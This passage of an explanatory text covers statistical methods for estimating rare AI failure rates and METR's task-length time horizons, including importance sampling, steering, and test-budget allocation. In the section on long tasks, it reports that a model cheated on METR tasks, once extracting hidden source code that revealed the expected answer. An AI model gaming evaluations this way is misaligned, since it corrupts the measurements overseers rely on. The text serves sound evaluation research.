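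A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Since the judge gives a fixed verdict on each answer, the ideal altered model would produce only harmful answers, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Angell and colleagues approximate this with activation steering. They average the model's internal activations over harmful examples and over safe ones, then add a scaled version of the difference to the activations while the model writes. This makes harmful answers more common without any training.

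Long answers make the weights unstable. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the altered model does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the two models' probabilities at each token, and they can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. The remaining tokens then have the same probability under both models and cancel out of the weight. With a switch after ten tokens, the same 5% difference gives a weight of 1.6. Angell and colleagues use a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to steer, how much to blend and when to switch.

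With 1,000 answers per request, the weighted estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues estimate that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers across their benchmarks, which also covered flattery and made-up facts in reply to harmless questions. The reduction was larger for rarer behaviour.

However, the ordinary estimates are a weak check at the lowest rates, because 10,000 answers contain on average one failure if the rate is 1 in 10,000. The comparison also excluded requests with no failures among the ordinary answers. Some of the weighted estimates are far too low to confirm by repeated sampling. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion, but a harmless-looking rewording raised it to 0.15%. Running the reworded prompt a few thousand times can easily confirm the higher estimate. The estimate for the original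 wording could be too low if the altered model rarely produced the original model's usual kind of harmful answer.

The evaluator also needs access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

#### Sampling without an altered model

Weighted ensemble sampling, a method from molecular simulation, draws only from the original model. For example, the evaluator starts 200 answers with a weight of 1/200 each and pauses them every few tokens. A scoring rule estimates how close each partial answer is to a failure. The evaluator copies the answers that score closest to failure, splitting the weight between the copies. It merges some of the others by keeping one at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and giving it their combined weight. Choosing in proportion to weight keeps the estimate unbiased. At the end, the total weight of the failed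 answers estimates the failure probability.

If a failure requires five steps and each happens one time in ten, only 1 in 100,000 ordinary answers will fail. Copying the partial answers that complete each step can provide enough of them to observe the next one. But copies share a beginning, so their results are not independent, and the method gains little if partial answers show no sign that a failure is coming.

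Angell and colleagues also mention that Dorman and others used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores a distribution through many small random changes, to find rare outputs. Dorman's group tested it mainly on how readable a small model's stories were, not on safety failures.

#### From single prompts to future use

Evaluators can use the failure probabilities of many prompts to forecast the worst prompt in a larger set. If F(t) is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a failure probability above t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. For example, if one prompt in 10,000 has a failure probability above 10%, the chance of at least one such prompt among 10,000 new ones is 63%. Angell and colleagues recount that Jones and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, for such forecasts, but approximated each failure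 probability by the probability of one fixed harmful answer because sampling took too many runs. Angell and colleagues instead used their own estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, and reliably predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. They split the rewordings at random, so both groups contained versions of nearly every request, and this tests prediction for new wordings more than for new subjects.

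### When the sample misses a kind of failure

The greatest danger of importance sampling is an estimate that is much too low but looks precise. For example, the earlier design that puts 99% of its 10,000 tests on flagged conversations leaves only about 100 for unflagged ones. The failure rate in unflagged conversations is 0.03%, so there is a 97% chance of seeing no failures there.

In that case, the evaluator would estimate a prevalence of about 0.124%, with a calculated standard error of 0.003 points. The true prevalence is 0.155%, more than nine of those standard errors away. The real standard error is 0.175 points, but the evaluator can't detect this from the sample because all of the extra variance comes from failures that aren't in it. In the remaining 3% of samples, a single unflagged failure has a weight of 99 and pushes the estimate above 1%. The estimate is unbiased only because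 these rare, very high results balance the usual low ones.

Liu found a milder version of this problem in simulations based on YouTube's sampling. Among samples of 1,000 reviews, those with no violations in the low-risk group gave standard errors that were 40% too small on average. In another simulation, ordinary 95% confidence intervals were unreliable with fewer than about 100,000 reviews. Liu got better results from the stratified Wilson interval, which in effect adds a few imaginary passes and failures to each stratum.

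The effective sample size would reveal the problem in the 99% design but can miss it in others. Suppose that 0.1% of traffic is in a language the classifier handles badly, that the model fails on half of it, and that each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of selecting such an input. These failures add 0.05 percentage points to the prevalence. A sample of 10,000 would contain no such input 99% of the time, and the observed weights would then look normal, with an average of about 0.999.

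Mixing in ordinary traffic limits the damage but may not reveal the failures either. If 1,000 of the 10,000 draws came from ordinary traffic, the evaluator could expect one input in that language, and there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no failure in that language. By the 3/n rule, a kind of failure that the rest of the sample never covers could occur in up to 0.3% of ordinary traffic and still be absent from the 1,000 ordinary draws. The upper bound an evaluator can put on the prevalence of unexpected failures therefore depends on the number of ordinary draws, however many risky inputs they test.

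### Gaps in the failure curve

A sampling distribution that works well for estimating prevalence can also leave parts of the failure curve with almost no data, because p(x)√f(x) is small wherever traffic is scarce. In the four-band example, suppose one conversation in a million reaches 5,000 turns and half of those fail. Under the square-root rule, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 0.2 such conversations on average. Missing them hardly affects the prevalence estimate, because they contribute only 0.00005 percentage points, but the evaluator would learn nothing about how the model behaves at that length.

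The values where the model rarely fails can also get too few tests. A sampler that has learned to favor two sevenths in the juggling problem will give a precise failure rate for that fraction and much weaker evidence about the others. An evaluator needs the low rates too, because measuring how much the failure rate rises requires comparing them with the high ones.

The evaluator can keep every length band in the sample by treating the bands as strata and using importance sampling within each. If the evaluator allocates tests to the bands proportionally, each band still needs a minimum number of tests.

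## A worked case: how success falls with task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely cited curve with a gap of this kind. The curve shows how often a model succeeds at software tasks of different lengths (the success rate is one minus the failure rate). The gap is at the lengths the newest models have reached, where METR has hardly any tasks to test them on.

### From task results to a time horizon

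*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon is a measure of task difficulty, not of how long the model works. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

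METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. Pay skilled people to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If there are no reliable times for a task, use an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
2. Run the model six times on each task, and review any runs that look like cheating.
3. Fit a logistic curve to the results and find the length at which it crosses 50%.

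As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies, the curve uses the logarithm of human time. If t is the human time for a task, h the horizon and β the steepness, then

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Each doubling of length therefore divides the odds of success by the same amount, 2^β.

### Five tasks at the long end

Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If horizons double every four months, as in some recent estimates, that interval covers about 11 months of progress. When METR added this model in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

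The best task lengths for fitting a logistic curve are those at which the model succeeds about 82% and 18% of the time. For a model with a horizon of 16 hours and a steepness of 1.22 (the value in the example below), these are about 4.5 hours and 57 hours. METR has plenty of tasks near 4.5 hours but almost none near 57 hours.

Running the five long tasks more times would not help much. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a newer model shows a similar pattern on the long tasks, with a 50% success rate on the mixed third. Running each of the five tasks six times would then give only about as much information as running seven different tasks once each.

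With so few long tasks, decisions about individual runs also matter more. In a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports that the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Suppose, for example, that a model tries ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on three and fails five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if it counts as success, and 29% if the evaluator drops the three runs with cheating.

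Some modelling choices have smaller effects. In a note on its assumptions, METR (2026) finds that capping task length at 8 hours lowers the 50% horizon by 10% to 15%. Changing the tasks also made little difference for older models. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026).

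METR's latest update, from November, is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. These tasks should help fill the gap, although estimated human times are weaker evidence of task length than measured times.

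### Two curves that agree until the data run out

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simpler curve for METR's results. It assumes that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, measured in human time. The success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the horizon as its half-life:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

If a long task consisted of many steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole, doubling the task's length would square the success rate. Ord judged that the resulting curve fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic one did, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he did not test this formally.

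Suppose a model succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 80% of 19-minute tasks (19.3 before rounding). Both curves can pass through these two points, with β = 1.22 for the logistic curve. The table shows what the two curves predict at other task lengths.

| Human time | Constant failure rate | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 95% |
| 19 minutes | 80% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 30% |
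| 4 hours | 6% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3.3% |

For tasks between 5 minutes and 2 hours long, the two curves differ by at most about 5 percentage points. If the constant-rate curve were correct, an evaluator would need about 500 different two-hour tasks to have an 80% chance of rejecting the logistic one. But at eight hours, one curve predicts nearly 19 times as many successes as the other, so an estimate extrapolated from shorter tasks depends almost entirely on which formula the evaluator chooses.

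A few long tasks are not enough to tell the two curves apart. The probability that the model fails all of five eight-hour tasks is 98% under the constant-rate curve and 68% under the logistic curve. To reject the logistic curve's success rate of 7.3% at the 5% level, the evaluator would need about 40 straight failures, since 0.927⁴⁰ is just under 5%. Even if the constant-rate curve were right, the model would have a 14% chance of at least one success in those 40 tasks.

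A success would be much stronger evidence. The chance of at least one success in five eight-hour tasks is 2% under the constant-rate curve and 32% under the logistic one. But a single undetected case of cheating could therefore lead the evaluator to wrongly reject the constant-rate curve.

The problem is worse for the most capable models, because the two formulas give clearly different predictions only for tasks much longer than the model's horizon. If a model's horizon is 16 hours, the formulas predict success rates of 71% and 70% on eight-hour tasks. The evaluator would need many tasks lasting several days to tell the formulas apart.

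The same difficulty arises for very short tasks. For a model with a one-hour horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time is 52 seconds on the constant-rate curve and 84 seconds on the logistic one. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and the results would be more sensitive to broken tasks and methodological choices.

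### Length as a property of the task

METR compares tasks that happen to take people different amounts of time, rather than setting their length, so anything else that varies with length could confound the comparison. Long tasks might be vaguer, for instance, or need knowledge that the model lacks. Some of the short tasks also came from a separate collection that METR made for the purpose. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that the original tasks all involved software engineering or research, but tasks differ greatly even within such work.

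OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate also varied with the kind of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for running models.

A change in the mix of task types could produce the whole drop from 46% to 35%. Suppose there were only monitoring and coding tasks, with success rates of 79% and 25% at every length. If monitoring made up 39% of the shorter tasks and 19% of the longer ones, the overall rates would be 46% and 35%, even though length had no effect. There is no reason to think the mix was like this, but the rates by length alone cannot rule it out.

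METR's November update may make it harder to separate the effect of task length from the effect of how much judgement a task requires. Newsroom America reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks as well as longer ones. Models may do worse on tasks that require judgement: METR staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the longest tasks also require the most judgement, lower success on them could be due to either. To separate the two effects, the evaluator would need short tasks that require judgement and long ones that do not.

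#### What a change in length means

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked whether a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. He fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, to results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere.

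Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch might reflect a change in the kinds of tasks along the range or a real feature of how models handle longer work. A better-fitting curve doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in the analysis, which widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR's averages use only the times of people who succeeded. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3.

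Doubling times changed much less, by under 10% in every variation. This is expected, since an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves the trend unchanged. ErnestScribbler notes one exception, which is that if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and the doubling time could be wrong as well. Checking this would require more data.

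### Setting the length

Two studies did set task length, by giving models more of the same work. This removes differences between kinds of task, but it works only for artificial problems. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because what it means by a long task can't easily be split into independent pieces. The curves from these studies therefore describe the effect of repetition and may not apply to METR's tasks.

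#### Arithmetic and other exact tasks

In *A model of errors in transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight kinds of task with exactly one correct answer. These included reversing a list, adding long numbers and listing moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The researchers varied the number of items or steps, c, and usually ran 200 samples at each length for each model, about 200,000 prompts in all. Any mistake in the answer counted as failure.

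If every step had the same independent chance of an error, accuracy would follow the constant-rate curve. Raju and Netrapalli found that this fitted poorly. They propose instead that small errors in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens affect the next one, accumulate with length. The model gives a wrong answer once the largest accumulated error crosses a threshold. Their formula is equivalent to

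accuracy = probability that a chi-square variable with q degrees of freedom is below q / (rc²)

Here r measures how noisy the model is, and q is roughly the number of directions in which it can go wrong. Accuracy stays close to 100% for short inputs, then drops quickly as they get longer. For very long inputs, it falls as a power of c.

For DeepSeek R1 reversing lists, the fitted values are r = 0.000227 and q = 4.2. These give an accuracy of 90% at about 48 items, 50% at 72 and 10% at 126. This drop is much sharper than that of a constant-rate curve passing through 50% at 72 items, which would fall to 90% at 11 items and not reach 10% until 239.

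The formula fitted most combinations of task and model well, but that doesn't prove the explanation behind it. A version that replaced c² with c, so that errors accumulated more slowly, fitted about equally well. Raju and Netrapalli preferred c² because it gave values of q that were easier to interpret.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The researchers suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they required one specific method, its accuracy followed the formula. Changing the length can therefore also change the model's method, and a single smooth curve will not show that change.

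The curve also depends on the prompt. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash multiply numbers by first turning them into polynomials, so that each digit was labeled with its place. In the fitted curves, the length at which Flash was right half the time rose from about 8 digits to about 17.

#### Following a plan over many turns

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied a longer interaction. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They supplied all the knowledge and instructions the task required, so any failure was an error in carrying out the plan.

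The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having answered every turn correctly. The researchers judged each update separately from earlier mistakes, and accuracy on individual turns still fell as the conversation went on, so the failure rate per step was not constant.

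A longer conversation contains more text and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen error rate and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was below its starting level, so length alone accounted for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors.

Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer. Some with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, which the experiment doesn't separate: the models were trained to get the task right instead of continuing the preceding text, or the history no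 longer contained their earlier reasoning.

Sinha and colleagues also tested how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate per step were constant, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude's about one in 1,900. Both models would look almost perfect on a short test. But the multi-turn results give reason to doubt that the error rate is constant, so it isn't safe to use these figures to predict performance on much longer sums.

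### Sharp thresholds behind a gentle curve

METR's curve pools many kinds of tasks, so its shape may not match the curve for any single kind. Controlled studies can trace the curve for one kind of task.

Suppose a model can do five kinds of work. It always succeeds up to a certain length and always fails beyond it, but the limit is 10 minutes for one kind, then 30 minutes, 1 hour, 2 hours and 6 hours for the others. An evaluator who tests all five kinds at each length would find these success rates:

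| Human time | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100% |
| 20 minutes | 80% |
| 45 minutes | 60% |
| 90 minutes | 40% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0% |

The pooled success rate declines gradually, although the rate for each kind of work drops from 100% to 0% at a single task length. With many kinds of work and suitably spread limits, the pooled curve would be exactly the logistic curve in the earlier example. The 7.3% success rate at eight hours would then mean that, on eight-hour tasks, the model always succeeded in 7.3% of the kinds of work and never in the rest.

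Pooling different kinds of task can also hide a constant failure rate. Suppose that three equally common kinds of task each follow Ord's formula, with half-lives of 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours. The pooled success rate at one hour is 47%, close to the 50% expected if every task had a one-hour half-life. At eight hours the pooled rate is 8.5%, compared with 0.4% for a one-hour half-life, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easiest kind. A few successes on 40 eight-hour tasks could therefore rule out a single constant rate for all tasks, but could not show that the rate varies within a task.

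GPT-5's results suggest that differences between tasks matter a great deal. If every task near its horizon had a 50% chance of success, six runs of a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. In METR's data, about two thirds of the tasks were all successes or all failures. A 50% success rate is therefore a poor predictor of the result on a particular task. The data don't prove that there are sharp thresholds, since the tasks differed in kind as well as length.

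An evaluator needs tasks of several lengths within each kind to find how success falls with length for that kind. METR's note on modelling assumptions describes about 230 tasks in about 80 families, an average of fewer than three per family, which is too few to fit separate curves. Fithian's item-response model, which estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each AI, can at least show which tasks are unusually hard or easy for their length. He recommends reading time horizons alongside plots that show this, especially as METR and others add longer tasks.

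## Answering both questions with one budget

An evaluator can use one budget to measure both the failure curve and prevalence. If they know the failure rate and the share of traffic in each range of X, they can multiply each rate by its share and add the results to get the prevalence. Software engineers estimate the reliability of ordinary programs this way and call the set of shares an operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that the same model can therefore be reliable for one user and unreliable for another.

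Suppose 50% of a business customer's conversations fall in the shortest band of the four-band example, 30% in the second, 15% in the third and 5% in the longest. If each band's failure rate stays the same, the model fails on 1.44% of this customer's conversations, more than nine times the overall rate of 0.155%.

### What the sum requires

The sum gives the right prevalence under three conditions:

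- The evaluator has tested every range of X that occurs in traffic. Leaving out the longest band would lower the estimate from 0.155% to 0.135%.
- The evaluator knows the traffic shares.
- Within each range, the test prompts fail as often as the traffic there does.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives the first and third as the general conditions for reweighting test results to a new population.

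Knowing the shares requires sorting traffic into the same groups as the tests. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested models that read the official hazard statements for chemicals, and grouped the chemicals by how many statements they had. That number is part of the answer, so nobody could sort incoming requests by it without first doing the task. They suggest that sorting real requests would require a feature of the input, such as molecule size. They had no usage log, so they assumed that chemicals with a single statement made up 20% of use. Letting this share vary from 5% to 35% widened the range of failure probabilities for their three-model system from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

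Usage data are often missing. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) simulated usage by assigning weights to benchmarks, so their overall estimates apply to a hypothetical user.

Where there is a log, sampling error in the shares is a smaller problem. If the evaluator estimates them from M logged conversations that are separate from the tests, the variance of the prevalence estimate grows by

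(s₁r₁² + … + sₖrₖ² − prevalence²) / M

In the four-band example, a log of 10,000 conversations adds only about 0.007 percentage points of error, and a log of 1,000 adds 0.02.

### How confounding breaks the sum

The third condition often fails when the evaluator constructs the test prompts. In the earlier confounding example, half of long conversations contain a hard request but only 2% of short ones do. Now suppose the model fails on 4% of hard requests in short conversations and 20% in long ones, but on 0.1% of easy requests at either length. Long conversations are still 1% of traffic.

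| Where the two rates come from | Short | Long | Sum weighted by traffic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations as they occur in traffic | 0.18% | 10.05% | 0.277% |
| Random prompts from traffic, length set by the evaluator | 0.20% | 0.59% | 0.201% |
| Prompts written by the evaluator, half of them hard | 2.05% | 10.05% | 2.13% |

Only the first row gives the true prevalence. The second row, the failure curve f(x), correctly shows the effect of making an average conversation longer. But its sum is 27% too low, because long conversations in real use contain far more hard requests than the average conversation. The third row's sum is nearly eight times too high, because half of the written prompts are hard at both lengths.

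Weighting by length alone can't correct either row. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) notes, for simulated survey respondents, that reweighting remains biased when the same recorded features lead to different responses in the test and target populations. If the evaluator has also recorded difficulty, they can weight the four combinations of length and difficulty by their traffic shares, which gives 0.277% from any of the three sources.

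### Half random, half equal

If the tests come from traffic, the third condition holds automatically, and the evaluator only has to decide how to divide them. Random sampling measures prevalence well and the longest band badly, while equal allocation does the reverse. A mixed sample combines the two. Costa, Satorra and Ventura (2004), in *Improving both domain and total area estimation by composition*, give the formula for J groups and a budget of n:

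tests in a group = k × (share of the group) × n + (1 − k) × n / J

With k = ½ and 10,000 tests, the evaluator draws 5,000 conversations at random from traffic and another 1,250 from each band. The table compares how much each band adds to the variance of the prevalence estimate under this design and under 10,000 random tests, also weighted by band. Variances are in units of 10⁻⁸.

| Length band | Random: tests | Random: variance added | Mixed: tests | Mixed: variance added | Mixed: standard error of the band's rate |
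|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 9,000 | 9.0 | 5,750 | 14.1 | 0.04 points |
| Second | 900 | 2.7 | 1,700 | 1.4 | 0.13 points |
| Third | 90 | 1.8 | 1,295 | 0.1 | 0.39 points |
| Longest | 10 | 1.6 | 1,255 | 0.01 | 1.1 points |

The standard error of the prevalence estimate is 0.040 points with the mixed sample and 0.039 with the random one. The mixed sample reduces the standard error in the longest band from 13 points to 1.1.

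The loss is small because the three longer bands, with only 10% of traffic, account for 40% of the variance in the random sample. The extra tests in those bands remove about three quarters of that variance, which nearly makes up for having fewer tests in the shortest band. The shortest band still keeps more than half of its tests because it also gets 1,250 from the equal half.

This requires using all 10,000 tests to estimate prevalence. Estimating it from the 5,000 random tests alone would give a standard error of about 0.056 points.

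Other values of k give different compromises:

| Part of the budget drawn in proportion to traffic | Standard error of prevalence | Standard error in the longest band |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.039 points | 13 points |
| 75% | 0.036 points | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 0.040 points | 1.1 points |
| 25% | 0.046 points | 0.9 points |
| 0% | 0.058 points | 0.8 points |

With k = ¾, the evaluator measures both quantities better than with a random sample. A purely proportional sample, which Costa and colleagues call best for estimating prevalence, is best only if outcomes vary about equally within every group. Here they vary more in the longer bands, so some oversampling of those bands improves the prevalence estimate too. If all four bands had the same failure rate, the half-and-half sample would do modestly worse than the random one, with a standard error of about 0.047 points against 0.039.

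Costa and colleagues tested the idea on a census of businesses in the 41 counties of Catalonia, estimating the average number of employees per business. With 2,050 businesses sampled, the mean squared error of the county estimates averaged about 80 for proportional allocation, 20 for equal allocation and 23 for the half-and-half design, which therefore kept most of the benefit of equal allocation.

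They reduced the errors further by pulling each county's estimate towards the overall average. Doing this to a failure curve is risky, because it flattens the curve where data are scarce. With 10 tests in the longest band, the weighting that minimises squared error would on average turn a 20% failure rate into an estimate of about 14%.

### When usage changes

Measuring the longest band well also helps if traffic changes. In the earlier example where this band grows from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, the evaluator can forecast the rise in prevalence to 0.334% without new tests. The standard error of this forecast is 0.041 percentage points with the mixed sample, almost the same as before the change, and about 0.13 points with the random sample.

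The forecast assumes that the failure rate within each band stays the same. If the new long conversations were mostly casual and failed only 5% of the time, prevalence would rise to 0.199% instead of 0.334%.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows the difference between the two kinds of change in a system that answers a request only when its confidence is high. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the system's precision fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer requests. When the outcomes changed but the inputs did not, comparing the old and new mix of inputs could not help correct the error, and detecting that kind of change requires fresh labels.

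Which rates to use also depends on the reason for the change. In the confounding example, suppose another 1% of traffic moves from short to long. If conversations like the existing long ones replace the short ones, half of the added long conversations contain hard requests, and prevalence rises from 0.277% to 0.375%. If instead a new feature makes ordinary short conversations longer, only 2% of them contain hard requests, and prevalence rises to 0.280%. The observed rate for long conversations gives the right forecast only in the first case. In the second, the evaluator needs to know what happens when a short conversation is lengthened.

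### Random prompts with assigned values

The evaluator can answer that kind of question with a crossed design. They draw base prompts at random from traffic and run each one twice, once at its natural length and once at a randomly chosen length. The natural-length runs estimate prevalence, as in deployment simulation, and the random-length runs estimate the failure curve for the requests people send.

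Survey researchers use similar logic in conjoint experiments, where people choose between profiles whose features are all randomised. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the effect of one feature as the change in a profile's chance of being chosen when only that feature changes, averaged over the distribution of the other features. That distribution comes from traffic in the crossed design, but the evaluator chooses it in an artificial scenario.

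With 5,000 base prompts, each run twice, 1,250 of the assigned runs fall in each band. If the failure rate at the longest lengths is 20%, its standard error is again 1.1 points. But the standard error of prevalence rises from 0.040 to about 0.055 points, because the assigned runs no longer count towards the prevalence estimate. The evaluator gives up some precision on prevalence to get a curve that confounding can't distort.

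Comparing the natural and assigned rates also shows how much confounding there is. In the two-length example, long conversations fail 10.05% of the time when they occur naturally and 0.59% when the evaluator assigns the length to random prompts.

The curve still depends on the mix of base prompts. If hard requests doubled from 2.48% to 4.96% of traffic, the assigned rate for long conversations would rise from 0.59% to 1.09%. *Estimation and Inference on Treatment Effects Under Treatment-Based Sampling* (2017) makes the general point that an effect estimated under one set of population shares may not hold under another.

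#### Prompts that cannot take every value

Some base prompts make sense only at certain values of X, so f(x) is undefined for them at other values. An evaluator can't cut a 200-turn conversation to two turns if the last message asks the model to correct something from turn 150. A request to convert miles to kilometres has no room for a goal conflict, so varying the conflict's strength would mean writing a different request. The evaluator should estimate the curve only for prompts that can take every value, and report what share of traffic they represent. The natural runs still include the other prompts, so the prevalence estimate is unaffected.

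In other cases a suitable version exists but the evaluator fails to produce it. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), which rewrote benchmark questions in different styles, found that how often the rewriting succeeded depended on the question's difficulty, so the rewritten set could contain too many easy questions. Suppose the evaluator in the two-length example manages to make long versions of 90% of easy prompts but only 30% of hard ones. The measured failure rate for long conversations would then be 0.27% instead of 0.59%.

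The paper groups questions by difficulty, measured as several models' average score on the original question, and weights each group by its share of the original set. This correction works if the prompts that remain after the rewriting are typical of others of the same difficulty.

### Allocating for several quantities

The half-and-half split is a rule of thumb. Statisticians have worked out more formal ways to divide a budget among several quantities, many of them for two-phase sampling.

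A common criterion, A-optimality, minimises the sum of the variances. *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators with multiple parameters* (Yang, Shepherd and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other strategies in ten simulated medical settings, choosing 1,000 of 10,000 records to check in four waves. A-optimality had the lowest total variance, or tied for it, in nine settings. Splitting the budget equally and optimising each part for one quantity, much as the mixed sample does, was at most 7% less efficient.

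Yang and colleagues gave their continuous variables the same variance to make the scales comparable, but prevalence and the failure rate of a small band are on very different scales. If the evaluator in the four-band example minimised the unweighted sum of the variances of prevalence and the four band rates, 63% of the tests would go to the longest band. The standard error of prevalence would then be 0.11 points, nearly three times that of a random sample. Yang and colleagues allow a priority weight for each variance, and the evaluator here would have to give prevalence a very large one.

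#### The maximin approach

Wang, Wang and Miao (2023), in *A Maximin Optimal Approach for Sampling Designs in Two-phase Studies*, avoid the problem of scale by comparing relative improvements. For each quantity, they calculate the fraction by which a design reduces the variance from that of a benchmark, such as random sampling. They then choose the design whose smallest improvement is largest. Since the benchmark is an allowed design, no quantity can have a higher variance than under the benchmark, at least if the evaluator knows the variances. In practice, they estimate the variances from a random pilot.

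In simulations with two treatment effects, random sampling would have needed 1.5 to 2.2 times as many measurements to match the full version of the method. The gain was smaller on data from an HIV trial with 2,139 participants. With outcomes measured for about 30% of them, the standard errors of three treatment effects were 5% to 6% lower than with random sampling.

The guarantee is less useful for a failure curve. If the targets include the rates in all four bands, the maximin design is the random sample, because adding tests to one band means taking them from another, whose rate is then measured less precisely. If the targets are only prevalence and the longest band's rate, the maximin design is the Neyman allocation. This reduces the variance of the prevalence estimate by 18%, the most any design can, but leaves a standard error of 3.7 points for the longest band's rate.

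A similar conflict arises when people check a judge's verdicts. Wang and colleagues describe a medical test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, for a disease that 20% of people have. Suppose a judge has the same accuracy, 20% of outputs are failures, and people check 30% of the outputs. The best rule for estimating prevalence checks flagged outputs more often. But this makes the variance of the estimated sensitivity 27% higher than random checking does, because the failures that the judge missed are all among the unflagged outputs. No rule based only on the judge's verdict can improve both estimates, so the maximin rule is again random checking. (Wang and colleagues report that specificity suffers, but the variance they give for random checking, 0.30, is what checking every output would give. At 30% it is 0.46, and the rule for prevalence lowers it to 0.43.)

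#### Setting tolerances

A third option is to state how precise each estimate must be and find the smallest sample that achieves it. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (Choudhry, Rao and Hidiroglou, 2012) does this by limiting the relative standard errors of the group means and the overall mean. For rare failures, limits in percentage points are often more practical, because a relative standard error of 10% in the shortest band would require about 100,000 tests.

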